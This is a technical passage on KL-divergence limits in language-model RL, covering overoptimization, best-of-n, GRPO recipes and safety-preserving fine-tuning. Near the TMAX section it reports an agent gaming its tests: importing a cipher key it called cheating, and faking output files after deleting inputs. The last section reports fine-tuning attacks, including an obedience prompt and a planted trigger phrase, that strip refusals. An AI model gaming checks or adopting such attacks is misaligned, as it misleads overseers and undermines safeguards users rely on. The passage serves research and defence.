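Suppose another hundred training steps make the average answer 0.1 standard deviations more helpful but also make one answer in 10,000 seriously harmful. Even if the harmful answer's gold reward is 20 standard deviations below a normal one's, it lowers the average by only 0.002. The average gold reward still rises, so training continues under the stopping rule. A rare harm will almost never trigger early stopping based on an average over ordinary prompts, however low each harmful answer scores.

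A separate safety test can do better, but it can miss rare failures if it has too few prompts. Human raters checked *Llama 2* for safety violations on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 prompts, a test of that size has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Even a perfect result on 2,000 prompts can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with much confidence.

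The divergence at the gold peak does not protect against harmful text either. OpenAI's 2019 targets of 6 and 10 nats were too loose to rule out offensive text, and the peak in the worked example came at 55 nats. To stop a run because of harm, developers would have to test checkpoints for harmful replies and decide beforehand what rate should end the run.

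## Counting optimization in nats and bits

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against divergence, using nats to measure how much optimization the model had undergone. If that measure meant the same thing for every model and method, developers could find one safe value and reuse it. The idea of measuring optimization on a single scale is older than language-model fine-tuning, and its first unit was the bit.

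### Bits as improbability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed such a scale in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes by preference and a measure of how common each outcome would be without any optimization. If p is the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then

$$\text{optimization power}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}\ \text{bits}.$$

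An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth about 40.

Yudkowsky thought that nobody could calculate this exactly for most real problems and offered it as an ideal for judging practical methods. The score also depends on the baseline. A solution that most people would find immediately scores low against what people usually produce but high against random guesses. Readers objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts and mostly reflects the size of the space of outcomes. In a later forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, one critic said it had little practical use.

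Yudkowsky's measure is closely related to KL divergence. Suppose a policy samples from the reference model until a response's score reaches a threshold, and a share w of the reference model's responses would reach it. Hilton and Gao of OpenAI point out in *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) that the policy's divergence from the reference model is then the negative logarithm of w. If one response in eight would reach the threshold, the divergence is 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 3 bits for reaching that threshold.

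But a policy that sampled only from the worst eighth of responses would also be 3 bits from the reference, though it would score almost zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n sampling uses n, the number of responses to choose from, in place of a threshold. Gao and colleagues credit the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling to OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries.

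To derive it, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and each is individually very unlikely, u is uniform under the reference. The highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln(n u^{n-1})\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the average of ln u under that density is −1/n. The result is about one nat less than ln n when n is large, since the best of n draws usually isn't exactly at the top 1/n mark.

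The table also gives the highest possible win rate against a single draw from the reference when the proxy is the judge. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this maximum is n/(n + 1).

| n | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 98.5% |
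| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 99.998% |

The first few nats of optimization can improve a model substantially. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, Hilton and Gao report that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference, and best-of-64 beat the version trained with RL. Going from 64 samples to 60,000 adds 6.8 nats but can raise the proxy's win rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

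### When the formula is too high

For years, researchers used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of returning the better output approaches 1, and the policy's divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps rising, because it counts each extra sample as more selection even when that sample repeats an earlier one.

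The formula is accurate when repeated responses are rare. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if every response has a probability below about one in 80,000. Long, open-ended answers easily meet that condition, but short factual ones often don't. Beirami and colleagues found a large error for "What is the capital of France?" even at n of about 20.

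The error becomes large when n is much greater than the number of draws it takes to find the top-scoring response. If that response has a probability of one in 100, the policy's KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however large n is, yet the formula gives 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

In another of their examples, the top-scoring output has a probability of one in 10,000 and four others share the rest equally. As n grows, the policy settles on the second-best output and the divergence levels off near ln 4, or 1.4 nats. The divergence rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear, and it ends at 9.2 nats. If that output were an exploit of the scorer, nobody could have predicted it from the stable reading of 1.4 nats.

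An upper bound is a cautious choice for a developer who wants to limit drift, but published comparisons that used the formula overstated how much divergence best-of-n needed.

### The ten-nat figure

Hilton and Gao also wrote that OpenAI's RL runs in settings such as summarization had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The reward models of 2022 stopped being useful at roughly ten nats of divergence on a few tasks. Hilton and Gao hoped that better reward models and better RL would allow much larger divergences.

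The peak also depends on which answers the reward overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, analyses a model with five possible answers and two flawed scorers. The first scorer gives its highest score to a poor answer that the reference model produces 0.5 per cent of the time. As n increases, best-of-n raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. The second scorer gives its highest score to a worthless answer that the reference produces half the time, and true quality falls from the start. Always giving the top-scored answer requires a divergence of 5.3 nats with the first scorer and only 0.69 with the second, so a 10-nat limit would permit both failures.

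*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and the divergence alone is not enough to tell which case applies. A single turning point makes the best n easy to search for, but the paper's search algorithm needs samples scored by the true reward.

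### A budget of one bit per update

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) fixes a budget directly in nats, though for a different purpose. It trains a language model on a single open problem, such as improving a mathematical bound or speeding up GPU code. Training starts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and runs for 50 steps. In each step the model writes 512 attempts, in 8 groups of 64, and all the attempts in a group start from the same earlier solution.

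Because one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones, the method gives better attempts much more weight in the update. An attempt with reward r has weight proportional to exp(br), where b is an inverse temperature that plays the role of 1/β in the formula for the optimal policy. The team found it hard to choose one b for all tasks. A large b makes updates unstable early in training. Later, when the attempts differ only slightly in reward, a small b gives them nearly equal weight and the model stops learning.

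They therefore fix the divergence and solve for b. For each group, the code uses bisection to find the b at which the weights' divergence from equal weighting is ln 2 nats, or one bit. Keeping the better 32 of 64 attempts at equal weight and discarding the rest would give the same divergence.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. With no reweighting, the successful attempt would have 1.6 per cent of the weight. The one-bit budget raises this to about 31 per cent, with b at about 3.4. If the attempt's reward were only 0.01 higher than the others, a fixed b of 3.4 would leave its weight at 1.6 per cent, but the search would raise b to about 340 and restore the 31 per cent. The budget therefore has the same effect at any reward scale, unlike a fixed coefficient.

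The one-bit limit is meant to keep any single update from moving the policy too far or depending on a few outliers. It works like a trust region because the code measures the one bit from the current policy. The limit applies to the weights that guide the update, not to how far the policy then moves, so 50 updates don't limit total drift to 50 bits.

A separate KL penalty pulls the policy toward the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1 on most tasks and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. The training details list these values and the ln 2 without deriving them. The team has little reason to care how the final policy behaves in general, because it keeps the best solution and doesn't deploy the policy.

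### Equal nats, different optimization

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. In their experiments, RL moved much further in KL from the initial policy than best-of-n did, both when improving the gold reward and when overoptimizing the proxy reward. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows only logarithmically with n. In RL, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, although RL still peaked at a higher gold reward.

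Part of the difference is that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. If it learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference uses one time in 20, this adds at least ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence and may leave the answers otherwise unchanged. But as calculated earlier, making a harmful response more frequent, from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100, can add only 0.014 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms, noting that very small but well-aimed changes could substantially alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

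Wahi gives an example in which the smaller of two shifts from the reference model does more harm. The reference model assigns equal probability to three worthless answers, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Shifting the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 nats and reduces the proxy's average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the overestimate to 0.40.

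A small enough divergence limits the damage from errors in the proxy. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi shows that a divergence of K nats can change the average error by at most M√(K/2). At 0.02 nats, this bound is a tenth of M. Above 2 nats it exceeds M, but the average error can never change by more than M, so at 10 nats the bound gives no protection.

The method of optimization matters even when the number of bits is the same. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) compares sampling new models until one passes a test with training a model to pass it. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are aligned and all 10 pass, along with 10 of the 90 misaligned ones. Drawing candidates until one passes applies 2.3 bits of selection and yields an aligned model half the time. Training a misaligned candidate until it passes could also move it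 into the top fifth by test score, which corresponds to the same 2.3 bits, but it might have learned only how to pass.

### Ten nats over 24 tokens or 10,000

OpenAI's 2019 target of 10 nats for the sentiment task covered 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token. Spread over 10,000 tokens, the same 10 nats would be 0.001 nats per token, less than 1/400 as much. The one-bit budget in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* covers attempts averaging about 16,000 tokens, or about 0.00004 nats per token.

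Length can also change during training. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, the average attempt by a tool-using model grew from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens over 100 RL steps, though part of the growth may reflect which attempts finished in time for each batch. At a constant 0.001 nats per token, the total divergence per attempt would rise from 10.7 to 18.3 nats. A controller with a fixed target for the total would raise β, even though the divergence per token had not changed.

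Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, because RL changes some tokens far more than others. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two RL-trained versions on competition mathematics. The next-token distribution had hardly changed at more than 83 per cent of token positions in one version and 98 per cent in the other. Yet when the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it wrote, accuracy rose progressively toward the RL model's level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of tokens accounted for half of the total change in log-probability on mathematics. If 10 nats over 10,000 tokens were concentrated in the same way, 500 tokens would account for 5 nats, averaging 0.01 nats each, ten times the overall average.

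A low total divergence can also include a large change in a rare context. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no limit on whole-response divergence can bound the largest divergence at a single token. If a policy changes by one nat in a context that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and does not change elsewhere, the total is 0.0001 nats.

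### Has anyone used these measures as a safety limit?

None of these works derives a number of nats or bits from a tolerated level of harm. Beirami and colleagues come closest to proposing a safety use when they suggest that their bound could help compliance or risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed policy stays near a safe reference policy, but they don't say how near it must be. They also warn that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can jailbreak a model, getting it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

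For best-of-n, the number of samples is a better basis for a safety limit than the divergence. The policy can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n samples is harmful, so its rate of harmful responses is at most n times the reference's. If the reference gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, best-of-64 does so at most 0.64 per cent of the time, however bad the scorer is. An RL policy with the same divergence as best-of-64, 3.2 nats, could do so about 42 per cent of the time. A team willing to accept one harmful response in 1,000 could allow best-of-10 without calculating the divergence.

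## Reasoning and agent models that weaken or drop the penalty

From 2024 on, developers trained many models using programs that check for correct answers or passing tests, instead of a reward model's scores. These checks don't reward fluent nonsense, so one of the main reasons for a KL penalty became much weaker. DeepSeek lowered its KL coefficient from 0.04 in early 2024 to 0.001 a year later, and several open recipes from 2025 and 2026 set theirs to zero.

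### GRPO and its KL term

Most of these models learn through GRPO or a variant of it. For each problem, the policy writes a group of G responses, a checker scores them, and the code computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. PPO usually trains a second network to predict how well the policy will do on a problem. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

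GRPO applies its KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward, subtracting β times an estimate of the divergence at every token. If all eight responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty contributes to that group's update, which moves the model toward the reference model.

In theory, the KL penalty should hardly affect accuracy under the optimal policy. A right-or-wrong reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so after GRPO divides by it, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by at least 2. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by at least e⁵⁰, which would make success nearly certain even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a billion attempts. Some newer systems subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves the difference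 at 1, but the conclusion still holds. If developers get better scores with a lower coefficient, the cause is probably the training process, because real runs stop well short of the optimum.

### From 0.04 to zero

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, used β = 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) used 0.001 for its reasoning models. Both reports list the value among other training settings. The coefficient is 40 times smaller in *DeepSeek-R1*, but the penalties over a whole response are closer than that because responses had also become much longer. The limit was 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* and 32,768 for most of the training in *DeepSeek-R1*. If every token drifted by 0.01 nats, the penalty on a full-length response would be about 0.41 standard deviations of reward in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.33 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

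By the end of 2025, DeepSeek no longer used one β for all tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularization, and in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none "can yield improved performance". DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single RL stage. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model with a scoring guide for each prompt on general tasks. A stronger penalty would make sense on the general tasks, since a model judge is easier to exploit than a rule, but DeepSeek's stated reason for varying the penalty is performance.

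DeepSeek also found a fault in how the penalty is estimated. When GRPO uses Schulman's estimator in the loss, each update pushes a sampled token's log-probability upward with a weight of π_ref/π − 1. If a token's probability is 0.1 under the reference model but has fallen to 0.0001 under the policy, the weight is 999, and that one token can outweigh the rest of the batch. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the response. After differentiation, the weight becomes ln(π_ref/π) times that ratio, which is about 6.9 for the same token if the policy hasn't changed since it generated the response. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates that accumulate and make training unstable to the old estimator. Some of the benefit that other teams saw from removing the penalty may therefore have come from removing this estimator.

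Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL penalty in *DAPO*, an open recipe for training on mathematics. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Developers of chat assistants had tried to limit this drift, but in *DAPO* it was an expected part of learning the task.

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model for coding and agent work. Its team started from an existing variant of GRPO and removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The β of 2 that the report lists for this stage is a bound on a probability ratio, not a KL coefficient.

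GLM-5 learns to reason without a KL penalty, but a form of KL control returns at the end of its training. Each RL stage can damage skills learned in earlier stages, so the final stage uses distillation to recover them, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and prompts drawn from those teachers' own training. For each token the model writes, the training signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the model's own. Averaged over the model's own text, this is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so maximizing it minimizes the divergence. Some of the teachers have already been through RL, so closeness to them doesn't imply closeness to the model before RL.

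Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Dropping the reference policy saves the computation needed to score every response with a second model. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that many teams training on checkable rewards omit the penalty for efficiency.

Lambert offers two more general explanations. The first is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The second is that RL tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, because it learns from the policy's own responses. As support for the second, the lecture cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that among policies that solve a new task, RL converges to ones with a small KL divergence from the original. The lecture also shows a run of about a million episodes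 at β = 0, on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. This tendency makes runaway drift less likely but doesn't limit how far the policy can move.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Developers who removed the penalty mostly added or tightened a trust region, which limits how far the model can move from the policy that generated the data. Lambert attributes this shift to agents. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, running commands and reading the results, and training systems often update the model before the agent has finished. These systems also use one program to generate text and another to compute updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical.

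Small mismatches compound over long responses. If the two programs' token probabilities differed by 0.1 per cent at each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token response would differ by a factor of about 22,000. Updates based on that ratio would be useless, even if the policy were still close to its reference model.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, handle this with DPPO, the method that Qi and colleagues developed as an alternative to PPO's clipping. TMAX is a recipe for training agents that work through a computer's command line. Its version of DPPO uses an approximation to total variation, a measure of how much probability has moved between two distributions. The exact value requires comparing the probabilities of every possible next token. The approximation considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, so the total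 variation is simply

$$|\pi_{\rm train}(\text{token})-\pi_{\rm sample}(\text{token})|.$$

TMAX masks tokens whose probabilities change by more than 0.1, which removes them from the update. Unlike PPO's clip, this rule keeps rare tokens whose probabilities have multiplied but are still tiny, and it masks common tokens whose probabilities fall by more than 0.1.

Like any trust region, the mask doesn't bound total drift. Ten successive changes of 0.098 would raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 without any of them exceeding 0.1, and TMAX trains for 500 steps.

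The table compares how four systems limit drift. The entry for Kimi K3 comes from Lambert.

| System | Penalty toward a reference model | Limit relative to the sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies by domain, sometimes none | masks below-average responses whose mean log-ratio per token is too high |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | none | masks tokens whose probabilities in the two programs differ by more than a factor of 2 |
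| Kimi K3 | none | masks tokens whose log-ratio is outside an interval |
| TMAX | none | masks tokens using a total-variation threshold of 0.1 |

In its agent stage, GLM-5 also discards responses started by a version of the model that is now too old. These limits all serve to keep training stable, and none is defined by the policy's behavior.

### References that move

Other developers kept the penalty but updated the reference model during training. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 periods. In the idealized case where each period reaches its optimum, 26 periods at β = 0.001 would produce the same policy as a single period at β of about 0.00004.

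*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, resets the reference model because the KL term can come to dominate the loss during a long run, and the policy then almost stops changing. Resetting the reference brings the term back to zero and lets learning resume. The team kept a penalty because it helped stability and kept the output varied. They pointed out that teams that had dropped it often started from models with no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their own starting model could already reason coherently, so drifting risked losing more.

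*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) penalizes divergence from a moving anchor, which is a running average of the policy's own weights. After each update, the anchor moves a small fraction μ of the way toward the current policy. If μ is 0.01 and the policy moves steadily in one direction, the anchor trails it by about 100 updates. The penalty therefore depends on how fast the policy has moved recently, and a policy that moves slowly enough can get any distance from its starting point while the penalty stays small.

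Resets and averaged anchors both remove the limit that a fixed reference places on long training. With either method, a policy close to the current reference may be far from the model whose behaviour developers checked.

### Evidence for keeping a penalty

A checkable reward can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues trained agents to operate phones and websites by looking at the screen and choosing an action, such as tapping or typing text. They rewarded the agent when its action matched the one in a recorded demonstration. But a screen often allows several correct actions, such as opening a menu or using a search box, and the recording contains only one. A match therefore shows that the action was right, but the agent may also miss the reward because it chose another valid route.

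This also makes progress hard to measure, because the cheap offline test, which counts matches on recorded screens, may not predict whether the agent can finish a task on a live device. Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability J of finishing a task of H steps:

$$J\ge 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta).$$

M is the offline score, η is the probability of choosing a valid action that doesn't match the recording, and C measures how much more often the agent reaches some screen than the recordings do. Suppose a task has 10 steps and the agent chooses a valid action 97 per cent of the time. If C is 1, the agent finishes at least 70 per cent of tasks. If C is 2, the guaranteed minimum drops to 40 per cent, even though the offline score is the same.

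Limiting KL divergence restricts both C and η, so it should make the offline score more informative, but the resulting bound on C is too loose to be useful. With a cap of ε nats at each screen, C can rise by at most H√(2ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps and ρ is the frequency of the rarest screen in the data. For 10 steps, a cap of 0.005 nats and a rarest screen that appears once in a thousand, the bound allows C to rise by 1,000. The team chose its coefficients by experiment.

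One study trained models with and without a KL penalty, using β = 0.005 for the penalized 7-billion-parameter models and β = 0.001 for the penalized 3-billion-parameter ones. The training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty. Without it, scores on both the offline and the live tests got worse as the reward rose, and the policy's choices became much less varied. Across checkpoints of both sizes, the correlation between offline scores and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without.

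The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores, in per cent, at four coefficients. The first two score columns come from recorded phone tasks, and the last comes from AndroidWorld, a live test.

| β | Correct action in one attempt | Correct action in four attempts | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
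| 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

The live results are weak evidence for any particular value. The percentages match 29 successes out of 115 tasks at β = 0.001, the best coefficient, and 25 at zero, a difference of four tasks. The drop in four-attempt accuracy at zero is more convincing, since all three positive coefficients scored at least 6.8 points higher. The difference in correlation matters more for judging limits on drift, because a developer who can't trust the test that is easier to run has to run the other one or go without. The same would be true of a test for harmful behaviour, but Yang and colleagues measured only task success.

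A penalty can also help when rewards are sparse. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on short sequence puzzles and rewarded it only when the whole output was correct. At a length of 7 tokens, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 66.6 per cent without it. At 8 tokens, the rates were 27.6 and 92.5 per cent, and at 9 or 10, GRPO learned almost nothing without the penalty. Giving the methods equal numbers of sampled responses didn't close the gap.

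Kaddour concludes that the KL term is GRPO's main stabilizer when rewards are sparse. His own method did better than either version of GRPO, with an error rate of 6.9 per cent at 7 tokens. It computes how probability should shift among the sampled responses and fits the policy to that target. The target is also the solution of a KL-penalized problem, but the divergence is measured from the policy that generated the samples. Removing this penalty made performance worse at every length he tested. Training on these puzzles is very different from training a large language model that already solves many of its training problems, where rewards are less sparse and a collapse is less likely to start this way.

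In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) wanted to limit drift for a reason more closely related to safety. RL on checkable answers can make a model's written reasoning hard for people and weaker models to follow, which makes the model harder to oversee. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write solutions jointly with a frozen copy of itself from before RL. A coin flip decided which of the two wrote each word. The reward depended on the joint answer, so the trained model gained nothing from reasoning that the weaker frozen copy couldn't continue.

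On competition mathematics, the resulting model did about as well alone as one trained with ordinary GRPO. When taking turns with a partner to write reasoning steps, it kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score, while the GRPO model kept 94.3 per cent. Both scores count a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The new model's reasoning was also slightly easier for the frozen copy to predict, at 0.118 nats per token against 0.129 for the GRPO model's.

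The team also tried regularizing GRPO directly toward the frozen copy, but this did not give the same combination of ability and compatibility. A KL penalty restrains even the few unusual tokens that make the solutions better, whereas writing with a partner penalizes only departures that make the joint answer fail. Closeness in KL was a poor substitute for the team's goal of preserving reasoning that a weaker model can use.

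### TMAX as a worked case

In TMAX, Ivison and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to zero. They built on a training library called open-instruct, whose current default, according to Lambert, is a fixed β of 0.05. They trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 13,565 artificial tasks, such as repairing a program or configuring a service. The model could use up to 64 tool calls per task, and automatic tests determined the reward.

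Lambert, one of the paper's authors, says the team tried a small KL penalty, which made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. An earlier version of the paper gives the same account. To limit collapse, the team relied on DPPO, groups of 32 responses per task, and higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs. Instability grew once the agent took more than about 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

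Ivison and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 steps and reported results for the checkpoint with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks, so that training datasets that led to a late collapse would not look unfairly bad. This is a form of early stopping that uses a benchmark instead of the gold reward. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 49.4 to 65.6 per cent. Its score also rose from 20.5 to 29.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used to choose the checkpoint, so checkpoint selection doesn't fully explain the improvement.

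The team gave up some stability for a higher reward when it set β to zero, and it used benchmark scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. It did not base any of these choices on how much harm it would tolerate. Under this selection rule, the team would have passed over a less capable checkpoint even if that checkpoint had cheated less.

The team addressed reward hacking by repairing the reward. Before training, a language model reviewed the tasks and judged that 76.4 per cent had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. In 10.9 per cent, the answer was available in the agent's starting files. The same model then rewrote the faulty tasks, and the team dropped those it couldn't fix. These figures give reason for caution about the argument that checkable rewards need less protection. A test suite is still a proxy, and most of these could have rewarded a wrong solution before the repairs.

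Ivison and colleagues did what they call a light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases of reward hacking. One task was to recover a cipher's key by analysing encrypted messages, but the model imported the key from the cipher's code. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, but that the instructions didn't forbid it. In the other task, the model accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the tests probably checked only the final state.

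Both runs scored zero, so the cheating did not inflate the benchmark result. But selecting checkpoints by benchmark score also cannot distinguish these runs from ordinary failures, such as an agent giving up. The check came too late to influence β, and the team leaves the connection between its recipe and the hacking to future work.

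## Penalties tuned to preserve safe behaviour

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. The starting model normally refuses harmful requests, but a small amount of customer data can undo those refusals, even when the customer doesn't intend it. A provider that limits drift here wants to preserve behaviour it has already checked. Researchers working on this problem have therefore counted harmful replies at several penalty strengths, which the developers of chat assistants and reasoning models mostly did not do.

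### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The original model complied with 1.5 per cent of harmful test requests. The fine-tuned model complied with 22.4 per cent after two updates and 87.9 per cent after six. Its divergence from the original model was much larger at the first few token positions than at later ones.

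They think this is because safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal. If the opening changes, so does the rest of the answer. Even before fine-tuning, the model continued harmfully in 42 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

They therefore gave each token position t its own coefficient. For a training answer y, their loss is

$$L=-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

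where the reference is the safe model before the customer's fine-tuning. The loss resembles DPO's, but applies to the tokens of one answer instead of a pair of answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues also derive it from a KL-penalized objective with a separate coefficient for every position.

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the training answer. This loss multiplies each push by 2σ(−β_t × m), where m is how far the token's log-probability has already risen, in nats. β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the resulting multiplier.

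| Rise so far (nats) | Token 1, β = 0.5 | Tokens 2 to 5, β = 2 | Later tokens, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.76 |

Once a token in positions 2 to 5 has become 20 times as likely (an increase of 3 nats), training has almost no further effect on its probability. The probabilities of later tokens can keep changing, so the model can still learn the customer's task.

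The team tried three attacks. One used the 100 harmful examples, another taught the model that it was an absolutely obedient agent, and the third planted a trigger phrase that switched off refusals. They also fine-tuned on harmless tasks, including summarising chat conversations (SAMSum) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table compares their coefficients with three uniform ones on Llama 2. All figures are percentages, and the attack rows give the share of harmful requests the model answered.

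| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | β by position | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Obedient agent | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
| Trigger phrase | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 |
| SAMSum summary score | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

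A uniform β of 2 produced the safest model but left it far worse at mathematics than before fine-tuning. The position-specific coefficients kept most of the safety and most of the learning. They passed two of the three tests for a safety criterion, because a count of harmful replies could have changed them and because the team kept them even though ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on GSM8K.

No one had set a limit on the rate of harmful replies. A provider unwilling to accept more than 5 per cent in any of these attacks would have had to reject the coefficients that varied by position. It would then have had to use the uniform β of 2, with which the model scored 2.1 per cent on GSM8K, or not offer the service.

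The coefficients give no protection at the very start of training, when the multiplier is 1 whatever β is, so the first updates can do as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning. The team therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates. Without that warm-up, the harmful-examples attack succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time instead of 4.6 per cent, and the obedient-agent attack 69.6 per cent instead of 8.1 per cent.

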